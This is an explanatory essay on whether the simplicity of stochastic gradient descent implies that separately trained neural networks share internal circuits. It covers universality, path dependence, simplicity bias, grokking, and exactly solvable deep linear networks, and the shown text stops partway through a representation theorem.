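# Does the simplicity of stochastic gradient descent imply that trained networks share internal circuits?

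## The argument and what "similar circuits" can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A training program sets them by showing the network examples, measuring the error in its outputs, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Nearly all modern networks, from image classifiers to the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained with variants of one short rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The rule fits on one line, but the networks it produces can have billions of weights, and the weights alone don't show how a network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by tracing the internal computations that lead from input to output.

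Some people infer that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) must work alike inside because they share a training rule. Critics answer that this confuses the optimizer with its product. The networks look like one kind of thing because the same procedure trained them and they are all called "deep learning", but that procedure doesn't force any two of them to use similar circuits, meaning similar internal machinery. Each network could have intricate circuits found in no other. In that case, a plan to understand everything SGD can produce would have no single thing to study.

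The critics add an argument from complexity theory, where a circuit is an arrangement of logic gates. Mathematicians have tried for decades to show that particular problems require large circuits, but they have not proved for any explicit problem in the class NP (problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly) that the number of gates must grow faster than in proportion to the size of the input. The critics say that if experts can prove so little about circuits in general, a general method for understanding arbitrary circuits is out of reach. This supports their conclusion less than it may seem to, because a proof that a problem requires large circuits must cover every possible circuit of a given size, whereas an interpretability researcher has one particular network and can run it, remove parts of it and measure what changes.

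The critics propose studying a particular network, such as GPT-4 or the Go program AlphaGo, that does something no programmer could write by hand. Researchers would find the parts that carry out inference or planning and work out the algorithm. One success would teach something about intelligence even if no other network used the same method. The critics expect little insight from studying the optimizer.

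A more hopeful reply is that SGD alone guarantees nothing, but networks that learn from similar data have a reason to arrive at similar algorithms. On this view, SGD will also in practice produce modules (parts with dense connections inside and few to the rest) and recurring motifs (small wiring patterns that appear more often than chance predicts), much as evolution does. However, *Evolution of Modularity* recounts that simulated evolution produces modules only under particular conditions. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, quotes a 2020 judgement by Chris Olah and colleagues that motifs may in the long run matter more than individual circuits, once researchers have a stock of well-understood circuits to start from.

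On this view, it makes sense to study networks as they form. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes a shift from analysing finished models to investigating training. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2025), compares this to biology, where fully understanding an organism requires knowing its evolutionary history. Her position conflicts less with the critics' advice than it appears to, because they doubt that the update rule explains much, while she is concerned with the whole history of a training process, which the rule alone does not determine.

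Whether the simplicity of SGD implies that trained networks share circuits is a separate question from whether they do share them. Even if the implication fails, networks could still develop similar circuits because of shared data, shared architecture or the demands of the task. Finding the same circuit in a hundred networks would therefore not show that the simplicity of SGD produced it.

### The rule

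One step of SGD looks like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

Here θ is the full list of weights, and the subscript t counts the steps. B is a small random batch of training examples, and L is the network's average error on that batch. The gradient, written ∇L, gives for each weight the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new value is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The program updates all the weights at once, then draws another batch and repeats. Popular variants such as Adam also adjust the step for each weight according to its past gradients. SGD here includes these variants, except where the difference matters.

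The formula contains no term for a circuit or an algorithm. Information about the task enters through L, which depends on the data, the measure of error and the architecture (the fixed plan of layers and connections that the weights fill in). The starting weights and the order of the batches add accidental differences. A short rule can therefore produce a network that contains a great deal of information from these sources.

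The simplicity of the rule is also different from the simplicity of the function that the trained network computes. The physicist Ard Louis discusses the function in *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, where he describes an inbuilt Occam's razor that helps explain why deep networks learn so well from data.

A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices. If two runs differ only in their seeds, data and architecture cannot explain any difference between the trained networks, so such pairs are the basic comparison for this subject. For example, researchers at Stanford trained five copies each of two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with different seeds, and released the weights along with about 600 snapshots from training.

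### Representations, features and circuits

A representation is the pattern of numbers, called activations, that the units in a layer of a network output for each input. If the layer has ten units, the words "cat", "dog" and "invoice" produce three lists of ten numbers. The lists for "cat" and "dog" might be close together and the list for "invoice" far from both. Many comparisons of networks use only this geometry.

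A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, in the simplest case with a single neuron. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron that activates strongly at the word "blue" and stays near zero otherwise. When a researcher changes its value, the output moves towards or away from blue-related concepts. Most neurons are less specific. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that one neuron may respond to both pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Researchers therefore often look for features in directions, which are fixed combinations of many neurons. One well-known direction governs whether a language model refuses a request.

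Definitions of "feature" vary, which affects what counts as similar. Barez and colleagues use the term for internal structures that correspond to human-interpretable concepts, and require that changing the feature changes the related behaviour. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of a representation that cannot be broken down further, whether or not people have a word for them. A comparison limited to features that people can name could miss similarities and differences among the others.

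A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform an identifiable computation. The standard example comes from transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers have components called attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again. Two heads work together to raise the probability that "Dalloway" comes next. The first marks each position with the word before it, and a later one, called an induction head, uses those marks to find the word that followed "Mrs" last time.

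The circuit that researchers report also depends on their method. One common method is to look for a minimal set of components that suffices to reproduce a behaviour. A network may contain several such sets, and Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation can capture a real causal pathway but omit others that contribute to the same behaviour. If two teams find different circuits in two networks, both networks may therefore contain both circuits. Researchers could also wrongly conclude that two networks share a circuit. Saphra cautions in Quanta Magazine that structures which look important may be vestigial, so a part common to both networks might do nothing in one of them. Testing whether networks share a circuit requires experiments that intervene on the parts in both.

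### Five levels of agreement

"Similar inside" can mean at least four things, and a further kind of similarity concerns only the outside.

| Level | What two networks have in common | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Input–output function | The same output for every input in some range | Everything inside, and outputs beyond that range |
| Representation | The same geometry of activations at some layer | How earlier layers compute it and how later layers use it |
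| Abstract algorithm | The same steps, described without reference to particular components | Which components perform the steps, and how many |
| Specific circuit | Matching components with matching jobs and connections | The numbering and scale of the components, and the rest of the network |
| Weights | Every number, in the same place | Nothing, if the architecture is the same |

A very small case makes the levels concrete. Let the task be to return the absolute value of a number x between −1 and 1. The hidden units apply ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Here are two networks with two hidden units each:

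$$A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

$$B(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) + 1$$

Both networks give the right answer for every x in the training range, but they use different algorithms. Network A separates the positive part of x from the negative part and adds the two. Network B computes −x as 1 − (x + 1), then adds 2x if x is positive. Outside the training range, at x = −2, network A returns 2 and network B returns 1.

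Whether the representations agree depends on the measure. At x = 0.5 the hidden activations are (0.5, 0) in A and (0.5, 1.5) in B, but each activation in B is a linear combination of those in A, plus a constant. Under a measure that ignores any such transformation, the two layers are equivalent. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity score from 0 to 1, ignores only rotation, shifts and overall scale, so it would be below 1 for these layers. A high similarity score therefore does not establish a shared algorithm, and the meaning of a score below 1 depends on which differences the measure ignores.

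Two networks can also match at one of the lower levels of the table and differ at another. Splitting ReLU(x) in network A into two units that each supply half of it changes the wiring but not the algorithm. If ½ ReLU(2x) replaces ReLU(x), the circuit stays the same but the weights change.

This shows that different circuits can compute the same function, so behaviour alone is not enough to establish how similar two networks are inside. It does not show that SGD would ever arrive at network B.

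### Why different weights need not mean different circuits

Comparing weights directly is nearly useless, for a reason that has nothing to do with what the networks have learned. Take a network with one hidden layer of ten units:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j \, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Each unit j has incoming weights w, a constant b and an outgoing weight v, and σ is a function such as ReLU. The output is a sum, so the order of the units does not affect it. Swapping units 3 and 7 together with all their weights changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. The circuit is also the same, because only the labels have changed. Ten units can be labelled in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so a single network of this kind can appear as up to that many different lists of weights. With two hidden layers of ten units, the maximum is 3,628,800 squared, or about 13 trillion.

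Random starting weights normally make every ordering of the units equally likely. If two runs with different seeds learned the same ten distinct units, the chance that the units would be in the same order is therefore one in 3,628,800. Researchers must match the units before comparing them, or use a measure such as CKA that ignores order.

Some parts of a transformer allow even more freedom. Its layers all read from and add to a running sum of activations called the residual stream. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation there singles out individual axes, so rotating the whole space preserves the computation if the weights that read from it and write to it are rotated to match. Comparing "neuron 12" of the residual stream across two networks therefore has little meaning, and one has to compare directions instead.

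### Universality and path dependence

Researchers use "universality" to mean that separately trained networks come to resemble each other. Weak universality is the claim that networks trained on similar tasks use the same general algorithm or family of solutions, though the details differ. Strong universality is the claim that they learn the same specific features and circuits. In the example above, two networks that both add the positive and negative parts satisfy the weak claim even if one uses two units and the other three. Networks A and B satisfy neither claim, unless the "family of solutions" is defined so broadly that it includes every correct method. The more precisely the algorithm is described, the more informative the weak claim is. Researchers have used small networks trained to multiply the elements of a mathematical group to test how specific the similarities between networks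 are.

Barez and colleagues define strong universality slightly differently, as representations converging on a shared canonical form. They judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak claim. They find less support for the strong claim, which rests mostly on similarity scores that recent studies have found to be fragile.

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. Applied to internals, it is the degree to which the final circuits depend on accidents early in training. If path dependence is high, the circuits that form early vary from run to run, persist, and shape whatever forms later. This may happen because an early feature already handles part of the task, which removes the error signal that would have built an alternative.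 If path dependence is low, runs end with much the same circuits whatever order they learn things in, and new circuits often displace old ones.

Hebbar and Hubinger treat this as several properties that may not occur together. Runs might differ along a continuous spectrum or fall into a few distinct groups. In their hypothetical example of distinct groups, some language models store the fact that apples are red in two neurons of the third layer, others store it in an attention head of the second layer, and none fall in between. They also leave open whether networks that stay consistent during training are the ones that vary most between runs.

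They remained mostly agnostic about which picture is right, and the comments on their essay included evidence for both. Induction heads form suddenly and at around the same point of training across a range of model sizes, which counts against path dependence. In favor of path dependence, one commenter pointed to work on transfer between datasets in which earlier training appeared to make later learning harder. Another argued that the answer probably varies between training processes. This commenter also argued that low path dependence is harder to prove because two networks will hardly ever have identical weights, so one must show that they are equivalent at some more abstract level on basically all inputs.

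Path dependence and universality are related but distinct. If strong universality holds across seeds, chance differences in training have little effect on the circuits, so path dependence is low. But low path dependence does not imply universality across networks in general, because runs that agree perfectly on one dataset and architecture may all learn a different circuit when either changes. High path dependence is compatible with weak universality if every run learns a version of the same algorithm.

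### What depends on the answer

How similar circuits are across networks affects how much of the work on one network applies to others. If strong universality holds, a researcher who has identified a circuit in one model can expect to find it in others, and tools built on it may transfer. If only weak universality holds, Barez and colleagues note, detailed findings may remain tied to a model family or task, and even a complete account of one model may fail to generalise. Researchers would know roughly what kind of algorithm to expect but would have to locate its parts again in each model.

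The critics' own proposal depends on neither claim, because an algorithm extracted from a single network is worth having whether or not other networks use it. But for checking each new model for a dangerous mechanism, a catalogue of known circuits is useful only to the extent that circuits recur, and failure to find a familiar circuit would be weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding ability.

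In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger argue that high path dependence makes inspection halfway through training more reliable, because what researchers find then tends to last, and makes early interventions more effective. It also means that two laboratories using nearly the same training recipe could produce models that differ in important ways. Low path dependence would make results more uniform between laboratories, but a late reorganisation of the network could invalidate what an earlier inspection found.

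## Whether a simple training rule must produce similar networks

A short training rule does limit, to some extent, what a network can be. Suppose someone wants to send a trained network to a colleague who already has the architecture and the training data. They could send every weight, or send the training program and the seed, which are far shorter, and let the colleague repeat the run. The argument that follows from this rests on definitions alone and is not a published result.

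Call the training program T, the architecture A, the data D and the seed s. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights θ, given A and D, is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns A and D into θ. Since T and s together do this job,

$$K(\theta \mid A, D) \le |T| + |s| + c$$

where the bars stand for length in bits and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. A billion weights of 16 bits each take 16 billion bits to write out. A training program of 2,000 characters takes about 16,000 bits, and a typical seed takes 32. If the software and the arithmetic are the same every time, any network that this program produces has a description of roughly 16,000 bits, however intricate its circuits look.

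Knowing that a program is short doesn't tell us how similar its outputs are, so a short training program need not produce similar networks. The hash function SHA-256, for example, is a short program that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Its outputs for the inputs "1" and "2" agree in about half of their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Each output has a short description, but nobody can use one output to guess the other without running the program. A program that ignores its seed and always prints zeros is also short, but all its outputs are identical.

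With architecture and data fixed, a 32-bit seed allows at most about 4.3 billion different networks, a tiny fraction of all possible lists of weights. But those networks could still be spread across the whole space of possible weights, so their small number doesn't imply that they are similar either.

Hash functions are designed to scramble their input, whereas each step of SGD tends to lower an error that all the runs share. That may well make the networks similar. The cause would then be the shared error and data rather than the simplicity of SGD, and a complicated optimizer that lowered the same error might make the networks just as similar.

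### Simplicity bias

The argument works better when it starts from the simplicity of the functions that networks learn. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to compute simple functions when many functions fit the data. If only a few simple functions fit, separate training runs should often learn the same ones.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, trace this bias to the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f.

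A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an explainer of this research, calculated how likely a single unit with random parameters is to compute certain functions. The unit receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if xa + yb + z is positive. If x, y and z are random numbers between −1 and 1, the unit outputs 1 for every input with probability 13/48, computes OR with probability 2/48, and computes AND with probability 1/48. It never computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, because no values of x, y and z give that function.

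For larger networks Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here K̃(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute exactly. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each additional 10 bits of complexity lowers the upper bound on a function's probability by a factor of about 1,000.

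The bound comes from describing a function by its place in a list of all the functions, ranked from most to least probable. A function with probability P is at place 1/P or higher on the list, because every function above it is at least as probable and the probabilities add up to 1. Its place can therefore be written in at most about log₂(1/P) bits. Anyone who has a description of the map can rebuild the list and look up the function, so a highly probable function always has a short description.

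The bound implies that highly probable functions are simple, but it allows a simple function to be improbable. XOR, for example, has a very short description, yet its probability in the small unit above is zero. A map with no bias would also satisfy the bound, since it would give each of the 2¹²⁸ functions a probability of only 2⁻¹²⁸. Valle Pérez and colleagues concede that the theoretical arguments "do not prove that maps are biased", so experiments have to determine whether real networks are.

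Their main experiment used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The 128 possible inputs allow 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated each function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and measuring how much repeated patterns would compress it. All the common functions had low complexity, and the distribution of the weights made little difference. By extrapolating from the measured frequencies, they estimated that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although no sample could reach the rarest functions. In a four-layer image network, the more probable ways of labelling 1,000 images were also simpler, by a different measure of complexity.

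### SGD against random sampling

These probabilities concern untrained networks, and SGD could in principle undo the bias. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does by comparing two ways of finding a function that fits the training data: training with SGD, and repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the settings that make no errors on the training data. The second would take far too long, so they estimated its results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers.

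In the main comparison, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Mingard and colleagues trained it a million times with SGD and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of both sets. The two sets shared 913 functions, which covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. A shared function's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The pattern was similar for Adam and other variants of SGD, and for networks that classified clothing or film reviews, though the correlation was looser in some of these tests.

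These results weaken the original inference, because if random draws yield nearly the same functions as SGD, then SGD's simplicity does not explain why the functions are similar. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from the map from weights to functions, which depends on the architecture, and that the choice of optimizer has smaller effects.

The experiment also provides very little evidence about circuits. A "function" here is a list of 100 labels, so two networks could share a function and still label other images differently. More importantly, a Gaussian process has no hidden units. It predicts labels from a fixed formula for how similar two inputs are. Its predictions closely matched those of SGD even though it has no learned circuit to compare with the network's.

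The earlier work also had no way to vary the strength of the simplicity bias and test its effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, because in tanh networks a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias. They trained networks with a narrow and a wide spread on half of the 128 inputs in the seven-input task, using the same variant of SGD for both, and tested them on the other half. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

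Even the weaker bias, from the wide spread, made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function halves with each bit, so the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. In the other network, the probability falls too slowly to offset the growing number of functions, so the network is much more likely to compute a complex one. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), attributes the success of deep networks to this cancellation together with structure in the data.

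The same training rule produced mostly simple functions from one distribution of starting weights and mostly overcomplicated ones from another. 2⁶⁴ functions fit the 64 training examples, so even with the strong bias, 1,000 runs from different starting weights arrived at many different functions, though these were similar in complexity.

The meaning of "simple" is also disputed. One commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* objects that the experiments concern particular kinds of compression, whereas Kolmogorov complexity allows every kind a computer can carry out. A reply, apparently from Mingard, agrees that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) criticises the suggestion that the networks' bias approximates the ideal form of Occam's razor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Any method of prediction favours functions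 that are simple by some measure, so finding such a bias doesn't establish a link with Solomonoff's ideal. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), no proof yet connects the simplicity of an individual network with success on new data.

### One function, many circuits

Even a perfect bias toward one simple function would not determine which circuit computes it. For example, the parity of three binary inputs a, b and c is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A circuit can compute it by taking the XOR of any two inputs first and then combining the result with the third. The three possible circuits have different intermediate values, so a researcher looking for "a XOR b" would find it in only one of them. But all three compute the same function, so the function's complexity, K(f), is the same for each.

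The probability of a function is the sum over all the circuits c that compute it:

$$P(f) = \sum_{c \,\text{computes}\, f} P(c)$$

The sampling experiments estimate the probability on the left side but don't show how it is divided among the circuits on the right. Suppose nine runs in ten learn parity and the three circuits are equally likely. Two runs will then both learn parity 81% of the time, but both will use the same circuit only 27% of the time. If one circuit were much more probable than the others, the second figure would be close to the first. Circuits that differ only in how their units are labelled count as the same here.

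A bias could also act on the circuits themselves. Many training programs include weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the overall size of the weights already strongly favours simple algorithms. It cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that relates the size of a network's weights to the size of a binary circuit that computes the same function.

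The two small networks for the absolute value of x, described earlier, show how such a preference could work. Network A adds the positive and negative parts of x, and its squared weights sum to 4. Network B computes −x and corrects it when x is positive, and its squared weights sum to 9. Rescaling B's units without changing its output lowers that sum only to about 7.8. Training that kept the weights as small as possible would therefore favour A, though both networks give the right answer throughout the training range.

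But a preference for small circuits may not single out one circuit. If the only available parts are XOR gates, the smallest circuit for three-input parity has two gates, and all three of the circuits above are that size. Something else has to determine which one a network learns, and in a training run this could be the random starting weights. All the runs would use the same general method, a chain of XORs, so weak universality would hold while strong universality failed. Some theorems show that gradient noise selects one representation in special cases, but they depend on more than the shortness of the rule.

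### Simple patterns first

Simplicity also affects the order in which networks learn. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported that early in training, a linear classifier (one that only adds up weighted inputs) could account for almost all of a network's improvement. The network learned more complex functions later and retained what the linear classifier captured, even when training continued until it made no errors on the training data.

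In 2022 Maria Refinetti and colleagues found that the image networks they studied first relied on simple statistics of the data, such as the average of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together, and used more complicated regularities only later. Nora Belrose and colleagues extended the finding to language models in 2024. They also showed that networks do well early in training on artificial data that match only the simple statistics of the real data, and then lose this ability. Later learning can therefore change how a network responds, even if some of what it learned first survives.

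A shared order of learning is a reason to expect separate runs to resemble each other, at least for a while. But networks that pick up the same regularities can still differ internally, because different arrangements of units can compute even a simple statistic. The order depends on the data as well as the training rule, because the data determine which statistics are useful.

### Which circuits gradient descent builds

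The sampling experiments leave open whether SGD has a bias of its own toward certain circuits. One hypothesis is that it favours general circuits, meaning those that help with many training examples. The hypothesis arose as an explanation of grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly.

The proposed mechanism is that training reinforces general circuits more often than narrow ones. Suppose a network has to memorise two question-and-answer pairs. It could use two attention heads, one for each pair, or a single head that handles both. The gradient reinforces each separate head only when its own example comes up, and in the meantime weight decay and updates for other examples weaken it. The gradient reinforces the single head twice as often. The argument is that, over a long training run, general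 circuits should therefore replace collections of narrow ones.

Critics of this account argue that a network that had memorised its examples perfectly would have almost no error left, and so almost no gradient to drive further learning. They think memorising requires a complicated function that a network never learns perfectly. It might give the right answer a probability of 0.95, while a general solution could reach 0.99. On their view, training drifts until it reaches the general solution, then quickly strengthens it. They also argue that gradually merging narrow circuits would normally produce smooth progress. Gradual merging may be how most networks learn, but it doesn't explain why grokking is sudden.

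The two sides tried to settle this with informal experiments. If the critics were right, raising the learning rate after memorisation might speed up the change. It appeared to do so for modular addition in one set of runs, but not for modular division or a permutation task, and the main critic accepted this as a point against his account. These failures didn't confirm the rival hypothesis, because nobody had measured whether general circuits received more support from the gradient.

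Another objection is that removing a narrow circuit that already gives correct answers would increase the error, so training may not replace it with a better one. A defender replied that a large network can hold both circuits at once and gradually shift its output from one to the other. But this requires the better circuit to have formed already, so the reply explains how a network could drop the old circuit but not how it would build the new one. If training often fails to replace circuits for this reason, accidents early in training could determine which circuits remain at the end.

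Even if training does favor general circuits, this preference gives only limited support to universality. All three circuits for parity help with every training example, so they are equally general. The preference would make lookup tables less likely in every run, but it would not determine which general circuit a network learns.

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* describes SGD as a greedy search that takes the easiest available improvement at each stage. Suppose one solution consists of two circuits, each of which needs ten weights set correctly and is useful by itself. If each weight had only two possible settings, blind guessing would need at most 2¹⁰ tries for each circuit, or 2,048 in all. A smaller solution that needs 15 weights, but is useless until all of them are right, could take 2¹⁵ tries, or 32,768. The example shows why a search in stages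 could reach the larger solution first, although SGD doesn't guess blindly.

This account predicts that a network will often learn several solutions to the same task. An experiment tested this with images that combined a handwritten digit with a background pattern, either of which was enough to determine the label. The network learned to recognize both at comparable rates. When the experimenters moved the weights in a direction that preserved digit recognition but disabled pattern recognition, the error from digits alone barely changed, but the error of the complete network rose.

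The second circuit was useful because the first was imperfect. Suppose each circuit classifies 90% of images correctly and picks one of ten labels at random for the rest, so that each is right 91% of the time. If the images that are hard for one circuit are independent of those that are hard for the other, only 1% of images (10% of 10%) are hard for both. After the first circuit has formed, there is therefore still an error signal to build the second. This limits one of the mechanisms for path dependence described earlier, in which an early feature removes the error that would have produced an alternative. That mechanism should be strongest when the first solution works on nearly every example.

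If networks learn every solution of similar difficulty, two runs may share more circuits than researchers would find by looking for one circuit per network. The proportions of these circuits may also differ between runs, particularly if training stops early or the network is too small for all of them. The evidence comes from small networks, and some of it doesn't fit this account. In a network that learned modular addition, circuits often formed in pairs or threes, whereas a purely greedy search should usually add them one at a time.

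A more ambitious account treats deep learning as program synthesis, the search for a program that explains a set of examples. It holds that networks succeed because training finds compact algorithms made of simple, reusable parts. Supporters point to image networks that detect cars by combining detectors for wheels and windows, and to the similar representations found in separately trained networks. If training found the simplest program for each task, and each task had only one, networks should converge on it. The experiment with digits and patterns suggests instead that training keeps partial solutions that work well enough together.

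Under the program-synthesis account, a lookup table and an algorithm are different programs even if they give identical answers, but nobody yet has a precise definition of when two networks contain the same program. Weights can change gradually from values that clearly implement one algorithm to values that clearly implement another, with no obvious point where the algorithm changes. The claim that training finds the simplest program is hard to test without such a definition.

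Supporters also leave open why convergence would happen. A task may have only a few efficient programs, in which case many kinds of search would find them, and a different optimizer should lead to the same circuits. Or it may have many, some of which gradient descent reaches much more easily than others, in which case a different optimizer might lead to different circuits.

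## Solvable models in which gradient descent selects one representation

For most networks, nobody can calculate which of the many possible solutions training will reach. Deep linear networks are an exception. They have several layers of weights with no nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, so they multiply the input by one matrix after another. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, which can be factored into layers in infinitely many ways. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that these networks still show many typical behaviours of deep learning, and that mathematicians can often solve their training exactly. They are therefore well suited to testing whether gradient descent selects one factorization and, if so, which part of the training procedure is responsible.

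### Two runs with the same outputs

Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has to return 6 times each input. It computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are 2 × 2 matrices. Write diag(3, 2) for the matrix that multiplies the first entry by 3 and the second by 2. Run A ends with

$$W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(3,2), \qquad W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(2,3)$$

and run B ends with the two matrices swapped. Both networks return 6x for every input. But the hidden layer holds (3x₁, 2x₂) in run A and (2x₁, 3x₂) in run B, so each run stresses a different input. Relabelling the hidden units doesn't remove this difference, and neither does rotating the layer. If the two inputs vary independently and by the same amount, the CKA score between the hidden layers is 72/97, or about 0.74.

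Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no noise, because it uses the gradient averaged over all the data. In a linear network it never changes the matrix

$$W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$$

When one input passes through a first-layer weight u and then a second-layer weight v, the output depends only on the product uv. The gradient for u is therefore some number times v, and the gradient for v is the same number times u. As a result, u² and v² change at the same rate, and u² − v² keeps its starting value.

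Suppose run A starts with u = √5 and v = 0 for the first input and u = 0 and v = √5 for the second, while run B starts with the two inputs swapped. The conserved matrix is then diag(5, −5) in run A and diag(−5, 5) in run B. For the first input, training has to reach uv = 6 while u² − v² stays at 5 in run A and −5 in run B. The only positive solution is u = 3 and v = 2 in run A, and u = 2 and v = 3 in run B. The hidden layers will differ however long the two runs last, because their starting weights differed.

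Weight decay removes this dependence. It shrinks u and v in the same proportion, which also shrinks u² − v², while gradient descent on the error keeps moving uv back towards 6. Simon and colleagues describe the limit of very slight decay and very long training, in which the run first minimises the error, then finds the smallest weights that keep the error that low. The squared weights sum to 26 in both runs above, but the smallest possible sum at minimum error is 24. A network reaches it when W₁ is √6 times a rotation or reflection and W₂ is √6 times its inverse. Two runs may still end with different rotations or reflections, but CKA is unaffected by that difference, so their score is 1.

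### Gradient noise as a penalty

Noise in the gradient can have the same effect without any weight decay. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, look for a modified loss on which smooth gradient flow would end up where SGD does with its finite, noisy steps. To a first approximation it is

$$F(\theta) = L(\theta) + \gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_B\lVert\nabla L(\theta;B)\rVert^2$$

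The middle term is weight decay of strength γ. The last term is the squared length of the gradient, averaged over random batches B and multiplied by a quarter of the learning rate η.

A network with a single weight w shows where the last term comes from. If the loss is w²/2 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step of gradient descent takes w from 1 to 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time takes it only to 0.905. Adding the last term makes the slope 5% steeper, so the flow reaches 0.900.

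Ziyin and colleagues call this term the entropy and its pull on the weights an entropic force, by analogy with forces in physics that come from random motion rather than from energy. The term is high where single batches still move the weights, even though these movements average out to zero. They illustrate the effect with ResNet18, a common image network. When they lowered the learning rate after 100 passes through the data, the gradients became larger, as expected if the high rate had been keeping them small. A second cut after 150 passes had little effect, which they attribute to the learning rate already being very small.

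In the two-input example, suppose the labels contain random noise, so that each training example leaves some error even when the network is right on average. If the inputs and the label noise both vary equally in every direction, the average squared gradient is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is then lowest at the solutions where this sum is 24, as with weight decay. Without label noise, every example's gradient would be zero at every solution, so the penalty would be the same for all of them.

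### The perfect Platonic representation theorem

The "Platonic representation hypothesis" is that large networks trained on more and more data come to represent data in the same way, even if their architectures and kinds of data differ. Ziyin and colleagues prove an idealised version for deep linear networks, and *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) goes through the proof step by step.

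The theorem shows that every hidden layer of one linear network matches every hidden layer of another, apart from rotation and overall scale, when both networks are at solutions with the lowest possible error and, among those, the smallest gradient penalty. The networks may have different depths, widths and starting weights, and each receives the data through its own invertible matrix. Fixed invertible matrices before and after the trainable layers stand in for the rest of a larger network. The labels are y = Vx + ε, where V is the mapping to be learned and ε is noise that doesn't depend on the input and affects every output. The layers must be wide enough to represent V, and there is no weight decay.

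The proof starts from a symmetry. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix T and the next layer by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. For example, T = diag(3/2, 2/3) turns run B above into run A. Almost all of the lowest-error solutions are therefore not aligned, and minimizing the error does not by itself favor the aligned ones.

The gradients do change along this family of solutions. A change that makes one layer's gradients smaller makes the next layer's larger, so the total is lowest when the two are balanced. Ziyin and Chuang then use the assumption about noise. At the lowest error, only label noise remains in each example's error, and this noise is independent of the input. They can therefore split each gradient into a factor from the activations and a factor from the error. Balance requires the two factors to vary in the same directions and in the same proportions.

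Together with the fixed product of the layers, this condition determines the representation:

$$h(x) = c\,R\,\sqrt{S}\,E\,\Sigma_x^{-1/2}\,x$$

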